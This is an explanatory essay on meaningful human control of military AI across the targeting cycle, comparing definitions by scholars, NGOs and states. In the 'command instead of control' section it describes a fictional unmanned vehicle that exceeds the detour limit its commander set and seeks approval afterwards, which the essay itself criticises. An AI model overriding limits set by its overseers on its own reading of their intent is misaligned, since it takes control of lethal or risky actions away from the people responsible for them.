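# Meaningful human control of military AI across the targeting cycle

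## The targeting cycle, the AI used in it and the question of control

Military targeting is the work of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it and finding out what the attack did. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence in most parts of that work. It detects vehicles in drone video, ranks people and buildings as possible targets, proposes which weapon to send and, in some weapons, steers the last stretch of the flight. Most governments and commentators agree that people should keep control over the use of force, but they disagree about what that control consists of. The answer depends heavily on the part of targeting being discussed.

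After speaking with more than fifty military practitioners, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof described targeting in Western forces as a cycle of decisions, in which people at several levels of command narrow the options long before anyone releases a weapon (*Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, 2018). News reports tend to present a strike as a single act.

### The six phases

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the cycle into six phases. Other forces divide much the same work into a different number of phases. Before phase 1, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, sets the aims of the operation and approves "target sets", which are broad classes such as air defences or supply depots. In phase 1, the commander of the joint force turns this guidance into objectives and tasks, sets limits on the use of force and decides how the staff will measure success.

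In phase 2, target development, analysts study how an adversary's systems work, such as an air-defence network, and look for the parts whose loss would matter. Ekelhof reports that this analysis alone can take many months. An analyst, or now a piece of software, then nominates a particular person or object as a target. The staff check that the target serves the commander's objectives, that the sources behind it are credible, and that both the law and the rules of engagement (the force's own orders on when it may use force) permit an attack. Targets that pass this validation go onto a joint target list, some with restrictions. Protected places go onto a no-strike list.

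In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists match each target with a suitable means, lethal or not, and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. In phase 4, the commander approves a prioritised list, which serves as a formal order, and assigns the targets to air, land, sea or other components. Those components plan and carry out the missions in phase 5. In phase 6, assessment, the staff establish what the weapon damaged, whether the target still functions and whether civilians came to harm, and recommend whether to strike again. Their findings go back into phase 1. In practice, the phases overlap, and new information often sends the staff back to an earlier one.

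### The six steps for a single target

Within phase 5, an attack on one target follows a shorter sequence, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In an attack on a mobile missile launcher, for example, a sensor picks up something under trees that may be a launcher (find). Analysts establish its exact position and confirm what it is (fix). Sensors stay on it, and on any civilians around it, because both can move (track). The staff choose a weapon, complete the estimate of civilian harm, check every restriction and obtain final approval (target). The crew then fires while watching the scene (engage), and analysts examine the result (assess). NATO adds an "exploit" step before "assess", for using any openings the attack creates.

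The amount of preparation behind a strike depends on the type of targeting. In deliberate targeting, the force attacks known, validated targets, either at a set time or on call. Staff have had days or longer to complete the legal review and estimate the harm. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or that the force locates, too late to be included in the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Some are already on the target list and lacked only a location. Others are unexpected, and staff must develop and validate them while they are in view.

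The time available can be very short. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* estimates that the older, manual process took 15 to 20 minutes or more from an observer detecting a target to the opening of fire. It treats that as too slow for the present war, since the enemy can move or hide in the meantime. The work done in phases 2 to 4 of a deliberate strike has to fit into the "target" step of a dynamic one. Planners may also combine the two types by preparing an attack in advance and launching it only when the target appears. These procedures do not cover close combat or self-defence.

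### Where AI enters the cycle

Five kinds of AI matter here, and they do different jobs at different points.

| Kind of AI | What it does | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Detects and classifies objects in images and video | Phase 2; find, fix, track; damage assessment |
| Data fusion | Combines imagery, location data and reports into one picture | Phase 2; find, fix, track |
| Ranking | Scores people, objects or weapons by resemblance or priority | Phases 2 and 3; the "target" step |
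| Language models | Answer questions in plain language, summarise, draft target lists and attack options | Phases 2 to 4; the "target" step |
| Guidance in the weapon | Recognises an object, follows it and homes in | Engage |

Computer vision was an early use of AI in targeting because drones filmed far more than people could watch. Ekelhof found that a single drone video feed occupied at least three technicians, that analysts got through only 10 to 15 per cent of the material, and that they spent 80 per cent of their time on chores such as counting objects and typing the results into spreadsheets. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to relieve them. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven grew from sorting drone footage into combining data from many sources, and that in late 2024 it gained a language model that commanders can use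 to generate target lists. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a demonstration in which the software turned an observed threat into a workflow, assessed the available assets and presented a commander with options.

Ukraine's ministry says that its vision software identifies 70 per cent of enemy equipment in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month, and can save analysts up to 90 per cent of their time on imagery. A commander also needs to know how often the software marks something harmless as a target, but the ministry gives no figure for this.

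Ranking is more delicate because it can concern individual people. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes a reported method in which software indicates a person as a potential target when data on that person's habits correlate with those of people already under suspicion. The output measures only how similar the habits are, so somebody still has to determine whether the person is a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun find little use of AI so far in setting the overall objectives of phase 1, apart from wargames that may shape them indirectly.

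Guidance software is used at the other end of the cycle. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats it as a separate case, which it calls "last mile targeting", in which a weapon with limited autonomy, or one that has lost its link to the operator, completes the attack by itself.

These programs seldom work alone. In AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes a series of algorithms, each with its own flaws, that feed into one another. If three programs in such a series are each right nine times in ten, and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 73 cases out of 100. Real errors are rarely independent, and people catch some of them, but an officer who receives only the final recommendation has little information for catching them.

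### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that detects, ranks or recommends while a person decides on the use of force. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Decision support can be used at any stage of the targeting cycle, whereas autonomous weapons act only when a mission is under way.

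Blanchard and Bruun explain that autonomous weapons and decision-support systems fail differently. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, the attack follows unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person accepts the output and acts on it. Control over the weapon therefore depends on limits that people set beforehand (types of target, area, duration) and on some means of stopping it, while control over decision support depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

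The same system can fall on either side of this distinction. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. A decision-support system can also become more autonomous in practice without any change to its code. Blanchard and Bruun regard it as effectively an autonomous weapon when operators passively approve whatever it recommends.

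The international debate, including the UN talks, began with autonomous weapons because a machine that kills without a human decision was the clearest and most dramatic case. Ekelhof argued in 2018 that this focus was too narrow. Much of target selection happens in phase 2, far from any weapon, and Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 per cent of all targeting. Software that determines which data those staff see, and how those data are labelled, may therefore influence who is attacked at least as much as software inside a missile does.

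Reports of decision support in Gaza and Ukraine gave the argument concrete cases. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what had been possible before. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that exactly how those forces used AI remained unclear, so the number is evidence of pace, not of how carefully anyone examined each target. There is still a case for treating autonomous weapons separately, since no person can catch their errors before they cause harm. Blanchard and Bruun think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify either joint or separate talks.

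### What the law asks of a person

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whatever software a force uses. Blanchard and Bruun report broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools, within limits, when applying this law, but remain responsible for legal decisions. Three rules of international humanitarian law govern attacks.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, though NATO members interpret this differently. The judgement concerns what a person or object is doing now. In Ekelhof's example, insurgents may run a command post from a hospital but leave within a week, after which local people return. Someone therefore has to know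 what evidence supports the classification and how old it is. States disagree about what to do when in doubt. NATO doctrine presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action, but the United States entered a reservation, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption. Whoever sets the confidence threshold of a target classifier takes a position in that dispute, even if they don't realise it.

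Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Software can help estimate how many people are near a building, but the military value of destroying it depends on the commander's aims at that point in the campaign, and there is no common unit for weighing that value against lives. NATO therefore tells commanders that a collateral damage estimate aids their judgement and does not replace it. HCSS's *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from a Dutch research centre, discusses the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a number of expected civilian casualties that a force sets in advance as a threshold for approving strikes. The note warns that the speed and scale of AI may worsen the risks of such quantification. A commander who compares an estimate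 with the cut-off must still judge whether the expected harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

The rule on precautions in attack requires a force to do everything feasible to verify its target and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The force must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. NATO reads "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. A person has to judge whether to wait, look again, use a different weapon or call the attack off, and must be in a position to do so. This rule bears most directly on time. If software saves an analyst an hour, a second look that used to be impracticable may become feasible, and then arguably obligatory. If the force uses the hour to strike sooner instead, civilians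 near the target do not benefit from the time saved.

### In the loop and on the loop

Soldiers and diplomats often describe human control as having a person "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person in the loop must approve each attack before it goes ahead. A person on the loop supervises the system and can stop it, but the system can proceed without approval. Both labels place a person at one point in the process without specifying what that person knows or how long they have to act.

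Air defence has the longest record of automation, and Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, examined systems that navies and armies have automated since the 1960s to counter fast, low-flying missiles. In the French Crotale, the software performs all the decision-making tasks in detection and tracking, and an operator on the loop has limited time to override it. Across such systems, operators in or on the loop often have only a couple of seconds to decide, sometimes after long stretches with nothing useful to do, and they may not be able to follow how the machine works. Bode counts these conditions among the factors in the shooting-down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and in two cases of friendly fire in Iraq in 2003, all of which involved systems with a human in or on the loop.

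The labels are also easy to claim. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, a small attack drone, says that an operator carries out its missions in full, with a "man in the loop". STM had earlier advertised an autonomous mode for the drone, and in 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it to attack militias without human supervision.

With decision support, the difficulty is less visible because a person does make the final decision. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes US Admiral Brad Cooper as writing in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot, and that AI can turn processes of hours or days into seconds. Both statements may be true, but they do not establish how much of the saved time goes to the person making the decision. The Ukrainian ministry likewise affirms the human-in-the-loop principle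 while treating the time from detection to engagement as its main measure of effectiveness.

Being in the loop does not always give a person more control than being on it. A crew that has spent a day limiting a weapon to one type of target, a small area and a short period, and that can watch it and abort, may have more control over the use of force than an officer who approves a long series of recommendations after a few seconds on each. The crew and the officer differ in their information, time, authority and ability to intervene, which are roughly what advocates of "meaningful human control" ask for.

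Anyone who designs meaningful human control, or judges after a strike whether it existed, faces three questions. What must a person know, decide and be able to stop at each step of the targeting cycle for the control to be real? Does involvement in the decision help operators trust the system where it is reliable and resist it where it is not? When a strike goes wrong, does a human's involvement make it possible to hold the right people accountable, or does it only provide someone to blame?

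## Competing tests of whether control is meaningful

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 while arguing for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) based the ban on a broader duty in international law to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. Lawyers, philosophers, engineers and soldiers have since attached different conditions to the phrase, and people who use those conditions as tests can reach opposite verdicts on the same strike.

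### Information, action and accountability

The NGO Article 36's first test of meaningful human control set three conditions. First, the operator and those planning the attack must have adequate information about the target area, why a specific object was suggested as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, an operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

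The information condition matters most. Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), written for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, notes that a person "in", "on" or "touching" the loop might only press a fire button whenever a light came on. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) uses this point as one of its two premises; the other is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. Because the 2013 conditions require knowing why a target was selected, they suit decision-support systems better than many later definitions, which concentrate on the weapon. An officer who sees a high score beside a building, but not the reasons for the score, does not meet the 2013 conditions.

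*Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016) expanded the list to require that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that people be able to judge, act and intervene in time.

Article 36's test is hard to apply when a single activation leads to many engagements. Suppose a ship's crew switch on a defensive system, which then fires at each incoming missile automatically. The crew started the attack with a positive act if the whole episode counts as one attack, but not if each interception counts separately. Article 36 accepts that one attack may include several target objects, but holds that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration, so the dispute becomes where one attack ends and the next begins. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament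 research institute (UNIDIR), noted that other speakers were already dropping the words "over individual attacks". Those speakers could mean control over a weapon system or over its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and a system might pass on one reading and fail on the other.

### Tests fitted to existing weapons

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group to which Article 36's staff belonged, proposed a stricter test. It requires commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the place under attack and to be able to react to any change since the attack was planned. They must take an active mental part in the attack, with time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm. There must also be a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack.

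Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that ICRAC's conditions described a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. People have fired at places they could not fully observe since at least the catapult, whose rocks could not be recalled after launch. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, added a humanitarian objection. A precision-guided munition may endanger fewer soldiers and civilians than a crewed bomber, yet ICRAC's conditions, taken strictly, could rule out the munition.

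Horowitz and Scharre worked backwards from practice. They looked at soldiers entering a building, a fighter pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, air strikes on planned targets, naval missiles and torpedoes, and the automated defensive systems that at least 30 countries then possessed. From these they drew three conditions:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
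2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

A fighter pilot and a person who presses a button when a light comes on both act on a signal from a machine. The pilot passes Horowitz and Scharre's test because he or she combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the situation, and judges whether firing is lawful and appropriate. For Horowitz and Scharre, it is enough to know how the missile will behave and where it is likely to fail, even if the pilot cannot recall it.

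This test is usable, but it favours weapons already in service because Horowitz and Scharre took accepted uses as the benchmark, so those uses can hardly fail. They argue that states would not adopt a definition that outlaws uncontroversial weapons, and that such a definition would not isolate what is new about autonomy. Yet they cite the friendly fire by Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003 as their example of a failure for which nobody might be held responsible. Armed forces had long accepted the Patriot, but that did not prove that its crews controlled it.

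Horowitz and Scharre's test has another weakness when applied to decision-support software. It allows an operator to rely on decisions by others, as a pilot relies on a lawyer, because the people who made those decisions are responsible for them. When an officer relies on a ranking program, there may be no other person who made the decision. Horowitz and Scharre's think tank, the Center for a New American Security, told the UN talks that the test's conditions helped explain control over existing weapons, but it left open whether states should adopt the concept (CNAS 2015).

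### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem through a theory of moral responsibility. Liu and Xu explain in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) that the two philosophers drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons for and against the action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for people and machines working together. The *tracking* condition requires the whole system, including its users and procedures, to respond to the relevant human reasons, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. The *tracing* condition requires that the outcome lead back to at least one designer or user who understood what the system could do and their own role in its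 effects.

A hypothetical strike shows how the conditions work. A commander wants to cut off fuel to an artillery brigade and orders attacks on the tankers that supply it. Software scores vehicles by their shape and how often they visit the brigade's depots, and nominates one. An officer approves the nomination after forty seconds, and a drone destroys the tanker, which was carrying drinking water to a village on the same road.

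To apply the tracking condition, an investigator asks whether the result would have changed if the reason for the attack had changed. The reason here was fuel, but nothing in the software or the procedure responded to what was in the tank, so the condition fails. It would have failed even if the tanker had carried fuel, because the same process would also have destroyed a water tanker. Tracking therefore has a considerable practical advantage, since investigators can use it to find faults in strikes that went well.

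Tracing fails here because no one person understood both what the score measured and how it was being used. The engineers knew that the score measured only shape and route, but they did not know that the staff treated it as confirmation of the cargo. The officer knew that approval would lead to an attack, but took "confirmed tanker" to mean a fuel tanker. If the officer's training had explained the limits of the score and the officer had approved the strike anyway, the outcome would trace to someone who understood. The system would still not respond to the cargo, so the force would have a person to hold responsible but no more control over which tankers it hits.

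The two conditions give little help when human reasons conflict. The commander's wish for speed, the legal duty to verify the target and the government's wish to spare the village may each call for different behaviour, and the term "relevant reasons" does not rank them. The conditions also do not specify how responsive a system must be. Liu and Xu describe the approach as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. The approach does not require anyone to be able to intervene during an attack, so an autonomous weapon that reliably responded to the right reasons could pass. That is a serious defect for those who want a person to decide on each attack.

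### Control spread over the targeting process

The tests so far mostly require someone close to the weapon, or one person who understands enough. Ekelhof doubts that an ordinary air strike has such a person at its centre. In *Autonomous weapons*, an article for the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she follows an F-16 pilot ordered to drop GPS-guided bombs on a military compound. The compound is a planned target, and the night is cloudy with heavy rain.

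Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, recommended weapons, aim points and a weather forecast. The estimate is low, provided the force takes the prescribed precautions. In the "find" step, the pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target. In the "fix" step, the pilot typically cannot confirm the target by sight in this weather, and relies on the aircraft's systems and the staff's earlier validation. Tracking the compound takes little effort because it does not move. By the "target" step, intelligence staff, lawyers and the commander have examined the legal questions and the risk to civilians. The pilot only has to load the coordinates and, because that risk is low, can often strike without requesting approval in flight.

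At the "engage" step the bomb's computer suggests when to release it. The pilot presses the release switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. Afterwards the pilot may be able to report that the bomb hit, but not what effect it had. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or does a legal analysis. On a dynamic mission the pilot may know still less, sometimes not even the type of target.

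This pilot resembles a person who presses a button when a light comes on, although many people would consider a crewed aircraft a plain case of human control. One can also argue that, if the briefing was good enough, the release was a conscious act with an expected effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks arguing about the pilot is probably a mistake, because several people had already taken the critical decisions in earlier phases of the cycle, some before anyone had considered a weapon. She therefore asks how the military organisation as a whole ensures control over those decisions, and proposes the term "distributed control". She thinks a threshold of meaningful control could still be useful if it applied to the whole process, but that rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting might weaken existing law.

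Sharing control among many people may leave none of them in control. In the tanker strike, the analyst could assume that the approving officer would check the cargo, the officer could assume that the software had checked it, and the drone crew could assume that somebody had. Horowitz and Scharre reply that each person answers for his or her own part, and that relying on others does not excuse blind trust. That works if the parts together cover the whole decision. They appear to do so in the F-16 case, because somebody established what the compound was. In the tanker strike, nobody was assigned to identify the cargo, so everyone could do their own job properly and the strike could still go wrong. A force that relies on distributed control needs a list of the judgements each strike requires, with a named person responsible for each.

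In *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2024) makes a different objection, about timing. She argues that control before a weapon's activation does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. One reply is that people have already chosen the targets by programming the weapon. Eggert answers that they may have chosen only a category, such as enemy combatants. The machine later selects the individual, and it may not be clear why.

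Eggert thinks the most promising use of control is to make someone responsible for failing to prevent harm that they could and should have prevented. But that person must have the time and means to intervene, which may remove much of the speed that makes autonomous weapons attractive. She suspects that demanding this kind of control amounts to banning autonomy in weapons. Her objection has little force in the F-16 case, because people fixed the exact coordinates and the bomb had no target to select. Distributed control is much less convincing when people earlier in the process have fixed only a type of target.

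### Conditions along the process and in the design

If control lies in the process, a test should show how one part of the process depends on another. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, combined elements from earlier definitions into five and arranged them in order. Awareness, meaning knowledge of the weapon and of the situation on the ground, informs both weaponeering (choosing a suitable type and quantity of weapon) and context control (limiting the circumstances in which the weapon operates). Awareness and context control make it possible to predict what the weapon will do. These four elements together lead to accountability, because it is hard to hold people liable for results they could neither know nor intend. The assessment after the attack involves a further form of awareness.

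The order matters to an investigator because an early failure undermines the later steps. Kwik lists three ways awareness fails: the user does not understand the system, trusts it too much (automation bias), or knows too little about the surroundings. The officer in the tanker strike did not understand the score, and a well-chosen missile and a tightly drawn area of operation would not have made up for that. The sequence fits less well where software influences the choice of target months before an attack, because Kwik describes awareness mainly as a basis for judging whether a weapon suits a particular attack.

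Liu and Xu's recent work on AI in general begins with the people who build the system. They divide human agency into the power to set a system's goals and final authority over crucial choices, and they require designers and institutions to define people's tasks, roles and responsibilities for the system's whole life. They would let AI handle routine tasks alone, require human supervision when the risk is moderate, and confine AI to a supporting role when the risk is high. The system must also act on human corrections. If a doctor rejects a diagnosis, for example, it must allow a revision and act on it. In targeting, the equivalent would be to keep a nomination off the list once an analyst has rejected it, unless new evidence arrives. Liu and Xu put autonomous weapons in the high-risk class, where a person makes the final determination, so an automated air defence system that has to fire within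 seconds would fail their test however carefully its crew had set its limits.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores control numerically by combining five ratings: how well a state understands the system, can predict its actions, can override it in real time, has time to intervene and can audit its decisions afterwards. Override has the largest weight, 0.30, but the paper acknowledges that no published study supplies weights for this set of conditions. Because the weighted ratings are added together, a weapon that nobody can override could still score as much as 0.70 if the weights sum to one and no separate minimum applies. A checklist that required every condition to hold would prevent a good audit trail from compensating for the lack of an override.

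### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace "control" with "command". They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in it. They object that an enemy can jam the link this oversight depends on, and that waiting for a person gives up the speed for which armed forces want autonomy. They also argue that armies assign responsibility through command. In mission command, which NATO and many Western armies say they follow, a commander states the purpose of a mission, the acceptable risk and the limits, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would treat a machine as such a subordinate. Kate Devitt introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, with the idea that commanders approve bounded actions in advance, much as patients leave instructions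 about future medical care.

In one fictional example, a commander tells an unmanned ground vehicle to take an unconscious soldier to a field hospital, to put concealment before speed, and to report with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message that does not get through, then takes the detour based on the commander's overall intent. The commander learns of the change partway through and approves.

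Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, which mission command expects of a good subordinate, but it is a troubling model for attacks. The vehicle exceeded its limit first and obtained approval later, which may be tolerable when the commander can still redirect it. If a weapon lost contact, enlarged its own search area and struck something there, later approval would be worthless. A test based on command would need some limits that the machine is never allowed to relax, whatever it infers about the commander's intent.

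The proposal has other requirements that are hard to meet together. The machine needs enough autonomy to interpret the commander's intent, its design must follow ethical principles, and it and the commander must communicate well with each other. Yet the case for delegation is strongest where communication fails. Mission command relies on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot take part in it, so they substitute the commander's confidence in a tested system. They aim to shape the constraints within which the machine chooses, without trying to predict each action, whereas Kwik and Article 36 make predictability a condition of control.

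Some of the disagreement is about words. Hepworth and colleagues reject constant supervision, which is close to ICRAC's test. But Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that no one can recall, and Ekelhof places most of the control well before the flight. A commander who sets firm limits, knows how the machine performs within them and answers for the result could satisfy either of the last two accounts without anyone renaming the concept.

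### Whether so vague a term can bind anyone

Crootof reports that several states at the UN talks found meaningful human control "too vague, subjective and unclear". Three governments could all declare support for it even if one took it to require a person in the loop, another only a person on the loop, and the third regarded the original programming as sufficient. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, find international consensus only on the principle that humans remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Even supporters of the requirement disagree about its content. More detailed definitions help only up to a point. Crootof expects that states adopting Horowitz and Scharre's conditions would argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training".

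Crootof nevertheless defends the imprecision because states often agree on a broad principle first and work out its content later. They agreed on the right to life, for example, despite their differences over abortion and capital punishment. The law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering. Those rules settle the extreme cases and leave room for good-faith disagreement about the rest.

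Her own example also shows the limits of this approach. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they were indiscriminate. The United States replied that mines which destroy or deactivate themselves were not unlawful as such. The general rule did not settle the dispute, and opponents obtained a separate treaty. Similarly, a person who presses a button when a light comes on would fail a bare requirement of meaningful control, but the requirement would not settle whether the officer in the tanker strike, who had some information and forty seconds, had enough control.

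Crootof argues that, at a minimum, no interpretation of meaningful human control may undercut distinction, proportionality or precautions in attack, and that states should reject any definition that increases control by putting soldiers and civilians in greater danger. People also disagree, more fundamentally, about the purpose of control. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish those who see it as a means of complying with existing law from those who see it as an additional rule, under which a weapon could obey every other law of war and still be illegal. One reason to want more than compliance, according to Eggert, is that the law permits some killing in war that is morally wrong.

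The definitions of meaningful control agree most on the need for information and least on whether anyone must be able to stop an attack once it has begun. Designers cannot wait for this disagreement to be resolved, because they have to decide how much information a user sees, how many seconds are available and which actions the user can stop, and be able to justify those choices afterwards.

| Definition | What people must know | What people must decide or do | Ability to stop an attack | What the system must be like | Who answers |
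|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013, with the 2016 additions | Context, reason for the target, aims, effects | Start each attack with a positive act | Timely intervention (added in 2016) | Predictable, reliable, transparent (added in 2016) | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack |
| ICRAC, 2014 | Everything relevant about the target area | Deliberate actively about target and harm | Required | No separate condition | No separate condition |
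| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to ensure lawfulness | Decide consciously | Not required after launch | Controllable by design, tested, with trained operators | Each person for his or her own part |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | At least one person understands the system and their own role | No particular act | Not required | Responsive to relevant human reasons | The person to whom the outcome traces |
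| Ekelhof | Different things at different stages | Several people take the critical decisions | No separate condition | No separate condition | People across the targeting process |
| Kwik | Weapon and situation | Choose the weapon and limit its context | No separate element | Predictable in that context | People whose awareness and choices made prediction possible |
| Hepworth and colleagues | The machine's performance limits | Set purpose, limits and accepted risk | No constant ability required | Able to interpret intent, ethically designed, communicative | The human commander, within the chain of command |

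## What states and armed forces require

Governments have written their own versions of human control, most of which rely on a flexible term such as "appropriate". Useful points of comparison are who must act, what they must do, and whether anyone can enforce it. By these criteria, national policies bind engineers and officers more firmly than anything the UN talks have produced, although a minister can change or waive them.

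### The American directive

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but American officials have said that the right level can vary with the weapon and the kind of warfare, and even between functions of the same weapon.

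The United States deliberately chose "judgment" over "control". In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks, it pointed out that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends may have full control of the weapon while exercising hardly any judgment. Article 36 had used its similar fire-button example to argue for a stricter rule, but the United States argued that a rule about controlling the weapon would address the wrong problem.

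More specifically, the directive requires developers to build a weapon that completes its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, and that otherwise stops or requests further input. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. Officers who authorise its use must take appropriate care and comply with the law of war. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before units receive them.

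Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, are exempt from this senior review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, so an autonomous weapon that finds and attacks soldiers could comply if it passed its tests and the officials approved it.

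The department's AI strategy of January 2026 did not replace Directive 3000.09. The parts of OpenAI's contract with the department that the company published at the end of February still cited the directive's version of 25 January 2023. However, the strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment of the AI, and it lists testing and certification among the obstacles. It also lets officials waive requirements that are not set by statute, which include directives. Since the defence act for 2024, Congress has required the department to report changes to the directive within 30 days, which gives legislators notice but no veto.

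### British and NATO policy

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise such a weapon in real time or control it by setting its operating limits beforehand, but the policy prescribes neither method.

British diplomats gave a fuller account in September 2026, in a debate automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). They separated judgement, which a person must exercise because the law applies to people, from "measures of control", which put that judgement into effect. Some of these measures govern people and others the weapon. On this view, a planner must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage and then choose measures that keep the weapon's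 use consistent with that assessment, but need not be watching when the weapon fires.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, cover all military AI, so they apply to a program that ranks targets as well as to a missile. They call for clear human responsibility, "appropriate human-machine interaction", and the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the principles are political commitments that each ally carries out in its own way, so an analyst who receives an unexplained score cannot invoke them against anyone.

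### The Red Cross position

The ICRC told the September session that people must control what a weapon does in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit its effects. It said that existing law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon.

The ICRC derives two prohibitions and a set of limits from this. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would also ban those that target people. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly envisage a realistic combat situation in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The paper adds that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

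For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants users restricted to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is always a military objective, but a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon, and a weapon that can recognise the bus may not detect the change. Under this rule, whoever programs the target profile would have a definite duty to include only objects that are military by nature. The rule would also have excluded the fuel tanker in the previous section's hypothetical strike, since a tanker becomes a target only through its use.

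### The UN draft of December 2025

The parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. From 2024 to 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted "elements of an instrument" without settling whether the instrument would be binding. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the campaign group Article 36 told a consultation in June 2025 that phrases like "context-appropriate human judgement and control" were "overarching shorthand" and that only specific obligations would give them substance.

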